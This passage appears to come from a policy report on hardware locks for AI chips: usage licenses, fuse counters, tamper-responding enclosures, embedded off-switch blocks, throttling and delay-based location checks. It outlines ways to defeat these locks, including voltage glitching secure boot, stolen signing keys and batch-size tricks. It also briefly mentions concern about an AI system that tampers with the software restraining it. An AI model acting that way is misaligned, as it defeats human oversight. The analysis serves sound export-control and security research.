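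Smaller licenses would reduce the loss. An owner with seven one-day licenses instead of one weekly license would lose at most a day of use at each restart. However, the chip would have to record seven times as many used licenses, and secure memory is scarce.

### Remembering used licenses

To reject old licenses, the chip needs to remember only one number, the highest license ID it has used. If it kept this number in ordinary flash, an owner could restore an earlier value and make used licenses valid again. Petrie would therefore keep it in a counter that only moves forward, the same kind of memory the lock already depends on to keep out old firmware.

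Petrie suggests building the counter from unused fuses on the chip. An ordinary binary counter won't work, because going from 01 to 10 means changing a 1 back to a 0. The simple solution is to burn one fuse for each license. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of bits to spare. If 100 bits have to last five years, or 1,826 days, each license must last at least

1,826 ÷ 100 ≈ 18 days.

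The table gives the trade-off for a chip that runs continuously for five years at 1.7 GHz and never restarts.

| Fuse bits needed | Length of each license | Cycles per license |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 183 days | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| 100 | 18 days | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| about 260 | 7 days | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| about 1,830 | 1 day | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ |

Petrie's sample license is thus slightly too small for a chip with 100 or even 200 spare bits. Restarts make the shortage worse, since each one uses up a license, however long that license was meant to last. A chip that restarts every week would exhaust 100 bits in less than two years. After that, it could no longer record a license as used, so it would have to refuse every new license or accept old ones repeatedly.

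The authorizer also has to number the licenses separately for each chip. O'Gara and colleagues instead describe a sequence that starts at zero for each operator. If an operator with 1,000 chips received one series for all of them, the chip that got license 1,000 would have to burn about 1,000 fuses to record it.

Petrie infers that the H100 has suitable memory because NVIDIA advertises rollback protection in the chip's documentation. The documentation doesn't show how much of that memory is free, so a designer would need to get this figure from NVIDIA before choosing the length of a license.

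Burning a fuse can also fail. *Embedded Off-Switches* notes that writing to antifuses, a similar one-time memory, depends on an external high-voltage supply that an attacker might disable. If the chip granted the allowance anyway, the count of used licenses would never rise. So the chip should read the bit back and add the allowance only if the bit has changed.

### Asking for a fresh license each time

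For chips with no suitable memory, Petrie proposes nonces as a fallback. Such a chip generates a new request at every startup, and the authorizer's software could approve a pre-authorized chip immediately.

The chip can stop the owner from loading the same answer twice without keeping a record of past licenses. It only has to store the nonce until the answer arrives and then delete it.

Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches*, written the following year, makes this the main method. Each of thousands of security blocks on the chip generates its own 128-bit nonce, and each block's allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. The paper estimates the chance that a new nonce matches one in an earlier license at about 10⁻²⁵, assuming 36 × 10¹² earlier licenses. But its inputs (a million chips, 1,000 blocks on each, and two licenses per block per day for five years) multiply to 3.65 × 10¹² licenses,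 which makes the chance about ten times smaller.

An attacker would do better to interfere with the random number generator. If he could make it repeat earlier outputs, he could reuse licenses. *Embedded Off-Switches* proposes combining several sources of randomness and adding some blocks that use no randomness. These blocks form each nonce from the block's ID and a license counter in antifuse memory. The paper estimates that a 2,000-bit counter would be enough for daily licenses over five years. Each of these blocks needs its own counter, so 1,000 blocks would need two million bits.

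Another weakness of random nonces is that they don't identify the chip that produced them. A registered owner could submit a nonce from a smuggled chip as if it came from one of his own, whereas a numbered license works only on the chip it names. Attestation would prevent this, but the chip would need a secret key to sign its requests, and the main design in *Embedded Off-Switches* deliberately stores no secrets on the chip so that an attacker has nothing to extract. Alternatively, the authorizer could limit how many licenses it issues to each owner. If an owner with 1,000 registered chips received only enough licenses for 1,000 chips, each smuggled chip he ran would leave one of his registered chips idle.

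### Isolated sites and hoarded licenses

Numbered licenses work well for air-gapped data centers, which have no connection to outside networks. In Petrie's account, the owner collects the chips' device IDs and sends them to the authorizer by email or through a web portal, with details of the owner, location and purpose if the authorizer requires them. Chip manufacturers could distribute the signed licenses from their existing servers. Someone then carries a batch of licenses into the site, which can last for weeks or months if the authorizer agrees.

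With nonces, data has to leave the site before every renewal. If a chip restarts while the courier is away, it loses its nonce and the new license won't work. Security staff may also object to the outgoing data, and *Embedded Off-Switches* acknowledges that it could raise concerns about leaks. Random numbers look the same as encrypted secrets, so an inspector couldn't tell whether the file contained anything else. The paper estimates the data at about 10 kilobytes, presumably for each chip, so 10,000 chips would send out 100 megabytes per renewal. Stealing a 140-gigabyte model this way would take 1,400 renewals, or 27 years at one a week, but passwords and encryption keys would fit into the first file. Petrie's firmware version would need only one nonce per chip, which at 128 bits is 16 bytes.

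*Embedded Off-Switches* recommends licenses that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as backup, in case a site loses its network connection. A running chip would then have time to renew its license, but a chip that loses power would not, because its allowance resets to zero. After a blackout, every chip in the building would need a new license from the authorizer before it could do anything. A site with numbered licenses in storage could restart without contacting the authorizer.

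The same stored licenses let an owner prepare for a cutoff. Petrie warns that owners could save licenses to keep their chips running after approvals stop. Because his licenses have no expiry date, a saved one is as good a year later. If an owner has *n* unused licenses for a chip besides the one in use, and each permits *N* cycles at clock speed *f*, the chip can keep running after the cutoff for at most

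(*n* + 1) × *N* ÷ *f*.

With the sample license, a chip at 1.7 GHz can run for up to 27 days with three spare licenses and up to 143 days with twenty. An owner could build up spares by requesting more licenses than needed or by leaving chips idle while licenses keep arriving.

Petrie's remedy is for the authorizer to issue more licenses only after receiving an attested report that the chip has used its earlier ones. If the authorizer keeps the latest issued license ID within three of the latest used one, the owner can never have more than three spares. A fixed expiry date, as in Foster's scheme, would also work on a chip with a trusted clock.

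Owners can't hoard licenses that depend on random nonces in the same way, because the authorizer can't sign a license for a nonce the chip hasn't generated yet. An owner might still load several licenses in quick succession to build up a large allowance on the chip, but the authorizer could notice the unusual number of requests, and the extra allowance would disappear the next time the chip lost power. Blocks that use a counter for their nonces are less safe against hoarding because their future nonces are predictable. The authorizer must therefore refuse to sign licenses for those nonces in advance.

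Fresh requests are probably the better choice for exports with a high risk of diversion. The new owner of a diverted chip would have only the allowance already on it, or none if he had to switch the chip off for transport. Numbered licenses are much more practical for a trusted owner with an isolated site, provided the authorizer limits the number of spare licenses.

### Intel On Demand

CNAS wrote in 2024 that some companies already used hardware operating licenses commercially. Later authors usually cite Intel On Demand as the example. It unlocked accelerators on Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors for particular tasks, such as moving data or balancing workloads. Ansari reports that RAND compared this product with offline licensing.

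Buying a feature is much like requesting a license. Lenovo, which sells servers with these processors, instructs customers to order the feature, wait for an authorization code by email, and read the processor's inventory number. Customers enter the code and the inventory number on a website, along with the machine's type and serial number, and download an activation key. They then install the key, restart the server, and upload a status report, which serves a similar purpose to the proof of use that Petrie wants from chip owners.

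The file format is also similar. According to Intel (2022), a license contains a 64-bit license ID, the inventory number of one processor, and codes for the features to unlock. The processor authenticates the license with a cryptographic key. It keeps a license count that only goes up, limits failed attempts between restarts, and reports when its license memory has reached 50%, 75% and 90% of its write limit.

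But Intel's format has no field for an amount of work or an expiry date. With the one-time version, the customer pays once and the feature stays on without any further decision by Intel. In Petrie's scheme, each license runs out, so the authorizer can stop the chip by not issuing another. Petrie's chip also does no computing at all without a license, whereas an Intel license controls only added features and the rest of the processor works without one.

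Intel also had a metered version, closer to a usage limit. The processor counts the time it has been switched on, by default in seconds, and keeps separate counters for paid features. The main counter only rises, and the processor can sign a fingerprint of the readings so that an outsider can verify them. The design resembles an attested odometer, but it counts time instead of FLOP. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, it was meant to charge customers only when they used the extra features.

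Ansari called On Demand commercially viable in April 2026, but that now looks doubtful. Intel archived the supporting software in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website, and Tom's Hardware concludes that the company has abandoned the program. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* adds that the newer Xeon 6 processors lack On Demand. Customers had objected to paying again for circuits already in processors they had bought. Nothing in the one-time license format would switch off features they had already unlocked when the program ended. But if an authorizer of usage licenses closed down, every chip that depended on it would stop once its last license ran out.

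## Making the chip stop when the allowance runs out

A smuggled chip may end up in a shielded room in an unknown city, with no network connection. An "off" signal might not reach it there, and its new owner would block the signal if he could. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* therefore proposes a lock that works as a deadman's switch, like the train handle that applies the brakes when the driver lets go. The chip runs only while it has recent permission, so its owner can't keep it running by isolating it.

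Some part of the chip must still read the allowance and be able to halt the work. Designers have proposed putting this part in the firmware of existing chips, in a dedicated security module, in a separate processor inside a sealed enclosure, or in thousands of small circuits spread across the chip. The choice affects how soon the lock could be ready and how much an attacker gains by defeating one component.

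### Firmware on existing chips

The quickest option is to reprogram processors that AI chips already contain. According to *Part II* of Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG study (2025), NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 small general-purpose cores on each GPU. Some of them run the GPU System Processor, which has access to everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. New firmware could make such a processor count down the allowance and block new work when it reaches zero. The processor is on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic units, so an attacker would have trouble reaching the signals between them.

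This option needs no new hardware, but it does need the manufacturer's help, because secure boot accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. The exporter would also have to install the firmware before shipping the chip, because rollback protection keeps a chip from returning to an older version but can't make an owner install a newer one.

The whole lock then depends on secure boot. An attacker can load altered firmware and apply a voltage glitch, a brief disturbance of the power supply, as the chip checks the signature. On a chip without glitch protection, the check may pass, and the chip will run firmware without the license rule. Manufacturers can make this harder by having the chip repeat the check and compare the results. Anyone who stole the manufacturer's signing key would not need a glitch and could unlock every chip that trusts the key.

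Firmware therefore works best when the chip's owner will not spend much on an attack or expects inspectors. It could also run on other components, such as the network card or the server's management controller, which may come from a different manufacturer. But data center operators and smugglers can replace these parts.

### A dedicated security module

The hardened security module that CNAS proposes would block a chip with outdated firmware or software as well as one with an expired license. The manufacturer could then repair flaws in the lock after a sale, because the owner would have to install the fix to keep the chip running. Petrie and Aarne suggest a similar rule for flexHEG, in which each license states the oldest firmware version the chip may use. An owner could then put off an update only until the current license ran out.

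Current chips have some of the parts CNAS wants, and CNAS expects that moderate development effort could fill the gaps. Protecting the module from physical tampering is harder and accounts for CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years.

A single module decides whether the chip can run, so an attacker who could forge its approval would unlock the whole chip. The license requirement is optional, so a manufacturer can sell the same chip with or without it, but the setting that turns it on needs as much protection as the license check. If inspectors visit, a tamper-evident module would be enough against adversaries who want to hide their tampering, but not against those who tamper openly.

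### FlexHEG: a guarded door and a sealed box

FlexHEG uses a separate processor to control whether the AI accelerator can run. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds the accelerator, its memory and this second processor, which later papers call the guarantee processor. All data and instructions for the accelerator pass through the Interlock, which the guarantee processor controls. When the license runs out, the Interlock can block instructions, leaving the accelerator idle until there is a new license.

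The enclosure protects the guarantee processor. One version has a fine conductor running back and forth through its walls, and a sensor measures the conductor's capacitance or resistance, which changes if someone drills through the wall. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, voltage glitches and sudden changes in temperature, and a battery keeps them running when the chip has no power.

If the sensors detect a break-in, the system erases its secret keys and permanently disables the accelerator before the intruder can reach the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this:

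- Capacitors can send a destructive voltage through critical parts of the chip. This needs no change to the accelerator's main die, so it could work on existing designs.
- Thousands or millions of antifuses (one-time switches that an electrical pulse closes for good) can leave the chip's circuits in a state in which they no longer work. The manufacturer has to design these into the chip.
- A small charge of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, can destroy the chip's surface. This is the most experimental of the three.

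A lapsed license and a detected break-in thus have very different consequences, and a designer has to keep the two responses separate. A late renewal should only stop the owner from using the chip for a while, but a false alarm from the sensors would destroy it. In Petrie and colleagues' version, losing both main and battery power also triggers the permanent response, so a chip left in a warehouse with a flat battery would destroy itself.

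Heat is a major engineering problem, since an enclosure that keeps tools out also tends to keep heat in. Petrie and colleagues work through the case of a solid copper wall 2 cm thick, with 700 watts flowing straight out of a chip with an area of 820 mm². The temperature difference across the copper is

(700 ÷ 0.00082) × 0.02 ÷ 401 ≈ 43 °C

where 401 is copper's thermal conductivity in watts per meter per degree. If the outer surface stays at 20 °C, the chip runs at about 63 °C. That seems workable, but NVIDIA's newer B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. Other proposals pass liquid coolant through the wall or blow air through a metal foam with no straight path for a tool.

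The Interlock also has to keep up with the accelerator. An H100's PCIe link carries 128 billion bytes a second, far less than the chip exchanges over NVLink or with its own memory. An Interlock farther from the chip has less data to handle but can monitor less of what the chip does. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating data takes about 75 operations per byte. This would use about 11% of the H100's 8-bit integer speed for all memory traffic, 3% for NVLink and 0.5% for PCIe. Dedicated encryption circuits could do the work instead. Ansari considers it an open question how much passing everything through the guarantee processor would reduce performance.

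Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% to satisfy a regulation, and 20% with high-level backing. Nobody has shown that a finished system would stay within these limits. Petrie and Aarne expect a simpler version, with a tamper-evident enclosure and an Interlock in the network card, to need $10 million to $100 million in research. Designing the guarantee processor alone would take 10 to 40 person-years.

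Repairs would add to the operating cost. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 H100s had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused most of the unexpected ones. If several chips share an enclosure that nobody may open, one failure can put working chips out of use. Operators could install spares inside, but they would have to pay for chips that mostly sit idle.

Ansari considers the enclosed processor easier to protect than scattered circuits but calls it a single point of failure. The supply chain is also a weak point, because accelerators stolen before the factory added the guarantee processor would have no lock unless each one could run only with its own paired processor. FlexHEG's designers want it to withstand openly hostile states, though Petrie and Aarne think such states can probably defeat today's best enclosures.

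### Thousands of locks on one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches* avoids relying on one guard. It spreads thousands of security blocks through the chip, each of which decides for itself whether to work:

1. When the chip powers on, every block sets its allowance to zero and generates a random nonce.
2. A controller on the chip collects the nonces and passes them to the owner, who sends them to the authorizer.
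3. The authorizer signs a license for each nonce, and the controller delivers each license to the right block.
4. The block checks the signature against the public key in its circuit. If the license is valid, the block adds the stated amount to its allowance.
5. The block subtracts one for each operation it performs and stops when it reaches zero.

The controller needs little protection because the blocks don't rely on it to verify licenses. An attacker who takes it over can discard or corrupt licenses but can't create a valid one.

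Each block also does a small job that the chip can't work without. Some blocks might add numbers, while others might direct data packets, sending a packet left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. The designer can choose jobs in parts of the chip where signals have time to spare, so the extra circuitry doesn't slow the chip down. The designer can also put the transistors for the job right beside those for the license check, so that an attacker who tries to cut out the check may destroy the adder or switch too.

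If each block counts its own operations instead of sharing a single meter, a block on a busy route will use up its allowance sooner than one on a quiet route, and the chip may fail as soon as the first essential block stops. The authorizer would need to set each block's allowance by its expected traffic or give every block enough to cover the busiest one. A designer would also have to ensure that a block with no allowance left reports an error, since a chip that keeps running without one of its adders could return wrong answers.

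#### Size and number of the blocks

The signature check takes up most of each block. A compact circuit for ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm, has about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator needs only about 70 more. *Embedded Off-Switches* rounds the total up to 40,000, so 10,000 blocks contain

40,000 × 10,000 = 4 × 10⁸ transistors

and their share of an H100 with 80 billion transistors is

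4 × 10⁸ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁰) = 0.5%.

On an 820 mm² chip, that is about 4 mm², assuming the blocks are as dense as the rest of the chip. The estimate leaves out the wiring that carries nonces and licenses to and from the blocks. According to the paper, fitting thousands of blocks into the layout could complicate the chip's physical design, even though they take up little space.

The block count may also explain an error in the paper's estimate of the risk of a repeated nonce. The paper's stated inputs, including 1,000 blocks per chip, give 3.65 × 10¹² earlier licenses, not the printed 36 × 10¹². Using 10,000 blocks per chip, as in the area estimate, would give 3.65 × 10¹³, close to the printed figure. The error doesn't change the paper's conclusion, because even with the larger number, the chance that any two nonces coincide during the five years is only about two in a trillion if the random number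 generators work properly.

The number of blocks matters more for communication. At 16 bytes per nonce, a chip with 1,000 blocks would send 16 kilobytes per renewal and one with 10,000 would send 160 kilobytes, compared with the paper's estimate of about 10 kilobytes. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each renewed twice a day, the authorizer would have to produce about 230,000 signatures a second. It could reduce the load by issuing longer licenses, but a diverted chip would then keep running longer.

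#### Safety in numbers

An attacker usually needs to succeed only once to compromise a computer system, but *Embedded Off-Switches* aims to make him disable many blocks without damaging the chip. If he has a 99.9% chance of safely disabling each block and has to disable all of them, he succeeds on 37% of chips with 1,000 blocks and on about one in 22,000 chips with 10,000 blocks.

This arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent and that every block matters. But an attacker might find a route through the chip that passes few blocks and rewrite his software to use only that route. The paper proposes that auditors check the layout to confirm that every path for data or computation passes through several blocks.

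A shared flaw would be worse, because if all 10,000 blocks use the same circuit, a mistake in it affects all of them. The blocks also trust the same authorizer, so a thief with its private key could license every block on every chip that accepts the key. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage.

The paper recommends mixing several types of block on each chip to guard against design flaws. Some could use other signature algorithms, including ones meant to withstand quantum computers. Others could use symmetric encryption, in which the block and the authorizer share a secret key. An attacker could then try to extract that key from the chip.

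One type uses no cryptography. The factory writes 10,000 random bits into the block and gives the authorizer a copy. The block's random nonce selects 50 of these bits, and a valid license must contain their correct values. If the authorizer issues about 100 licenses over five years, an eavesdropper who records them all learns at most 5,000 bits. For an average request, the eavesdropper would then know about 25 of the 50 bits and have to guess the rest, which takes up to 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year at one per second.

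But the estimate assumes that the attacker keeps working on an average request. If he can restart the block for a new nonce after every wrong guess, he will sometimes get a request in which he already knows most of the bits. His chance per guess is then about (3/4)⁵⁰, so he needs about 1.8 million guesses on average, which take three to six weeks at one or two seconds each. The chip should not depend on these blocks alone, but they could add to the protection from the others.

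The paper's main adversary is a secret, well-funded project with perhaps $1 billion to spend on unlocking chips in large numbers, or $100,000 per chip for 10,000 chips. In CNAS's terms, this is a covert adversary with unusually large resources. The paper also considers a state that attacks the chips openly and may have helped to design or manufacture them, but it treats defending against such a state as the more ambitious goal. Ansari notes that the blocks are spread across the chip with no tamper-proof boundary around them. A manufacturer could also put a chip with embedded blocks inside a secure enclosure.

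### Full halt, reduced speed or gradual throttling

Most of these designs halt the chip completely. Ansari reports that RAND's version of offline licensing instead cuts an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance. That might let a lawful owner run diagnostics and save work while waiting for a license.

A smuggler would gain little from the remaining 1%. In this state, 10,000 H100s do as much work as 100 licensed ones, so they would need about eight years instead of 29 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

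Petrie and Aarne consider giving flexHEG a basic set of fallback rules that no later update could remove. These might let the chip run at reduced speed, or at full speed only in small clusters. Owners would then know the worst that a future authorizer could do to them. However, rules generous enough to protect owners would also limit what the authorizer could enforce. The manufacturer also could not fix a security flaw in the fallback firmware without the owners' cooperation.

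Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose slowing the movement of data inside the chip rather than shutting the whole chip down, because a shutdown also stops harmless programs. The circuits they use are similar to ones that designers already use for other purposes. Their main concern is an AI system that behaves dangerously and can tamper with the software meant to restrain it.

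The researchers tested ten possible controls in Accel-Sim, a program that simulates a GPU cycle by cycle, with settings that imitate NVIDIA's A100. The workloads came from two stages of running a language model. During prefill, the model reads the prompt, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. During decode, it writes its answer piece by piece and spends much of its time waiting for memory.

Three of the four selected controls act on the L2 cache, a fast memory that all the GPU's cores share, and the fourth acts on the smaller "shared memory" inside each core. The table gives the loss of speed at the strongest setting, which cuts capacity to one-eighth of normal or makes the delay eight times as long. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit.

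| Control | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Longer L2 delay | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Fewer L2 responses | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Fewer shared-memory ports | 63% | 17% | none |

The controls add very little hardware, and each switches in one clock cycle, but performance takes longer to settle. During prefill, it settles after about 5,000 cycles with fewer shared-memory ports and about 80,000 with a smaller cache. The cache takes longer because data already in its closed part stays usable until other data replaces it. Ma and colleagues give the longer time as about 50 milliseconds, but 80,000 cycles at the A100's 1,410 MHz last only 57 microseconds.

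These controls are a weak penalty for an expired license. After an 80% loss of speed, a smuggler with five chips still has the equivalent of one at full speed. The simulations did not test whether training would slow by the same amount, but if it did, 10,000 H100s could still reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about five months.

A single control is also easy to work around. Lengthening the L2 delay hardly affects prefill, and shrinking the cache hardly affects decode. In further simulations, the most effective control changed as the batch grew from 512 to 1,024 rows of data. An owner who knew which control was active could choose batch sizes that reduced its effect. A usage lock would therefore have to apply at least two controls together, but most pairs slow the chip by less than their separate effects would suggest.

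Most of the six other programs that Ma and colleagues tried, which included scientific computing and graphics, slowed much less than the language model. They count this as an advantage, but it may be a disadvantage for export control, since a weapons laboratory could still use a diverted chip for physics simulations. Lowering clock speeds would suit an expired license better because it slows all kinds of work, which is what an authorizer would want. Ma and colleagues set clock controls aside for the same reason. With the chip's internal network at one-eighth of its normal clock speed, prefill lost 87% of its speed and decode lost 59%.

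The throttle also needs a trigger. Ma and colleagues leave the detection of dangerous behavior to others, but suggest that a classifier on the chip or a signed command from a trusted authority could activate the throttle. A smuggler could block the command, so an export lock would have to start the throttle automatically when the allowance reached zero. Ma and colleagues also assume that nobody can alter the chip's hardware, which is risky when the owner has physical access to it.

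### Prototypes and paper designs

Of the four approaches, only FlexHEG has published designs that mention a prototype. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported that a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts was under way. Each unit was to cost less than $5,000, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend the proof of concept to meet all their security requirements. Tamper-responding enclosures for cryptographic processors are already on sale. As of April 2025, IBM and Private Machines sold four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for such equipment. Nobody appears to have adapted such an enclosure to the heat and data traffic of an AI accelerator.

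None of the other three approaches has been built as a complete lock, though chips on sale have the secure boot and internal processors that a firmware version would use. Engineers have published compact circuits for the signature check and random number generator in Petrie's embedded blocks, but *Embedded Off-Switches* reports no test chip that combines them. Ansari, writing in April 2026, rates hardware off-switches as "requires R&D". Ma and colleagues have run their throttles only in simulation, and their measurements on a real A100 covered only how heavily the unthrottled workloads used the chip.

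## Deciding when to issue a license and who holds the keys

A chip's signature check confirms only that someone with the authorizer's private key approved the license's exact contents. A license obtained with a false address would still pass, so the authorizer must establish compliance from other evidence before signing.

To comply, a chip must have a permitted owner, be in a permitted place, and be used for permitted work. It can meet two of these conditions and fail the third. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) describes a GPU in a Singapore server that could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. Its location would be the same either way. The table shows what an authorizer could learn from each kind of evidence.

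| Evidence | Owner | Place | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Last recorded owner | Last recorded site | Nothing |
| Customer checks | Who controls the company | Little | Stated purpose, and who rents the chips |
| Inspection | Whether the owner still has the chips | The site on that day | A little, from records and staff |
| Location check | Nothing | Maximum distance from a trusted server | Nothing |
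| Workload attestation | Nothing | Nothing | Amount and type of computing |

### Registries, customer checks and inspections

In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) recommends combining location checks with a central chip registry. If the registry listed each chip's ID, owner and site, the authorizer's software could check every license request against it. This check would catch a request from anyone other than the recorded owner, or two companies requesting licenses for the same chip. It would miss an owner who sells a chip and keeps requesting licenses for it.

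Customer checks have to go beyond whether the buyer exists. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Confirming that the buyer was a real company would not have stopped that deal. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced restricted NVIDIA chips reaching China through university purchases and Southeast Asian transshipment, and examined the ownership structure behind a $4.6 billion chip importer.

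Petrie recommends unannounced inspections to look for tampering and confirm that chips are where they should be. An inspector need not examine every chip. Suppose 5% of a site's 10,000 chips are missing. If the inspector picks 60 IDs at random and asks to see those chips, the chance that all 60 are present is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%.

The inspector must pick the IDs from the registry, because a sample taken from the racks can't include missing chips. Sampling is much less likely to detect small thefts. If only ten chips are gone, the same inspection will miss the theft 94% of the time.

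### Measuring distance with a signal

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would accept inspections, sworn company statements or location signals as evidence of where chips are, according to Infobae. Paperwork alone is weak evidence. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that a man accused of sending servers worth over $300 million to China with documents for shipments to Malaysia and Singapore was arrested in October 2026. Infobae, relaying MIT Technology Review, describes location signals as the hardest of the three options to evade and says the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University concluded in September 2026 that they were also the cheapest. IAPS estimates that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

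GPS is a poor choice for checking a chip's location because its signals are easy to fake and often don't reach the inside of a data center. Internet addresses are also unreliable. In October 2026, the security firm Lava found 32 of NVIDIA's B300 GPUs at addresses that appeared to be in China. As The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* reports, Lava cautioned that a proxy could have routed the traffic through China while the hardware was elsewhere. A smuggler could also use a proxy in another country to hide chips that are in China.

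Delay-based location verification avoids this problem by timing a signal. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its private key and sends it back, and the landmark verifies the signature and records the round-trip time *t*. If signals travel at speed *v*, the chip's distance *d* from the landmark is at most

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* ÷ 2.

Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 km per millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore receives the reply after 6 milliseconds, the chip is within

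200 × 6 ÷ 2 = 600 km.

A determined owner might use radio links, which carry signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, so the safer limit is 900 km. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. A proxy in Singapore wouldn't help a chip in Hainan, because the message would still need about 13 milliseconds to travel from Singapore to Hainan and back.

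A slow reply reveals little about a chip's location, because at fiber speed a 200-millisecond reply is consistent with any distance up to 20,000 km, halfway around the world. An owner can delay replies on purpose, but AI Frontiers points out that the resulting range of possible locations would be suspiciously wide. Busy networks also slow honest owners' replies, so a landmark should send many signals and use the fastest reply. Each millisecond spent signing a reply adds 100 km to the distance limit at fiber speed.

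According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the location accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which corresponds to a timing error of a third of a millisecond at fiber speed. That accuracy is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two neighboring data centers. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could achieve good accuracy worldwide. A system aimed at detecting smuggling could use fewer, and its operator could rent servers instead of building them.

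The test locates the chip's private key rather than the chip, and an owner might extract the key and move it to another device. Petrie told AI Frontiers that NVIDIA's key is on the chip and very difficult to remove, though specialized tools might do it. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a GPU by physical characteristics of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

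Quantum methods might eventually make it harder to fake a position. Physicists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology verified a device's position between two stations 195 meters apart, according to Help Net Security's *Quantum position verification could lock remote hackers out, NIST shows* (2026). One of them expects practical use to be more than a decade away. Even then, the test would show only that some device was in the right place, so the authorizer would still need to know that it was the licensed GPU.

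Location checks also don't work at isolated data centers, where chips can't respond to a landmark's signal within a few milliseconds. At those sites, the authorizer would have to rely on inspections or require the owner to connect the chips briefly for each check.

### What Fleet Intelligence can show

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is probably the commercial product that comes closest to providing the location evidence an authorizer would want. The customer installs a small program on each server, and a dashboard groups the GPUs by site and shows their utilization and faults. NVIDIA also lists integrity checks and attestation among the product's functions. The program is open source and only reads data, which it sends to an NVIDIA cloud service, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Before the release, an NVIDIA official said the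 software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with NVIDIA's servers, TRT World reported.

On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said it would require some overseas AI cloud companies to use the tool so that they could verify their chips' identity and location in Commerce Department audits. NVIDIA will also check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. NVIDIA says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Voltgrid News notes that no outside party has checked that figure and that NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement.

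Fleet Intelligence works with Hopper GPUs, including the H100, but provides attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so an authorizer would have less reason to trust its reports about an H100. Voltgrid News also relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. TechSpot reports that the software cannot disable GPUs. A licensing scheme could therefore use it for evidence but would need a separate mechanism to disable chips.

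The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has since rescinded, set a precedent for making permission depend on such evidence. It created a status called National Validated End User for approved data center operators. Applicants had to be able to verify that their chips had not left the destination country, and the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook notes that BIS named delay-based checks as a possible method. The status governed the export of chips, not their operation.

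*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that a chip disable itself if it cannot confirm its authorized status because of relocation, tampering or an expired license. Leaving the decision about location to the authorizer gives the owner more leeway. If a location check fails, the current license keeps working, and the owner has until it expires to repair a network fault or arrange an inspection.

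### Evidence about use

To find out whether a cloud company rents its chips to forbidden customers, the authorizer would need the company's records of who pays for each account and who controls the payer.

Attestation could help check limits on the amount of computing. If the secure meters and cluster-wide logs that researchers have proposed were available, an owner could use a signed report to show that no training run had exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. Rules about purpose are harder to check. A model that translates film subtitles and one that translates intercepted phone calls can require the same matrix multiplications, so even a perfect meter might not distinguish them. The authorizer has to rely on contracts, customer checks and investigations to enforce those rules.

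Software would have to approve most requests. It could approve a request if the registry entry matched, the latest location check had passed, and no inspector had reported a problem. Staff could then concentrate on new customers, recent changes of ownership and failed checks.

### A regulator, the chipmaker or several states

A regulator such as BIS has the legal authority to refuse a license and can compare requests with export records. However, AI Frontiers describes BIS as badly underfunded, and licensing would add to its work.

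The chipmaker already knows its direct customers, but Petrie argues that it probably should not decide who gets licenses because it has a conflict of interest. For example, refusing a license could bring bad publicity and would cut off a customer who might otherwise buy the next generation of chips.

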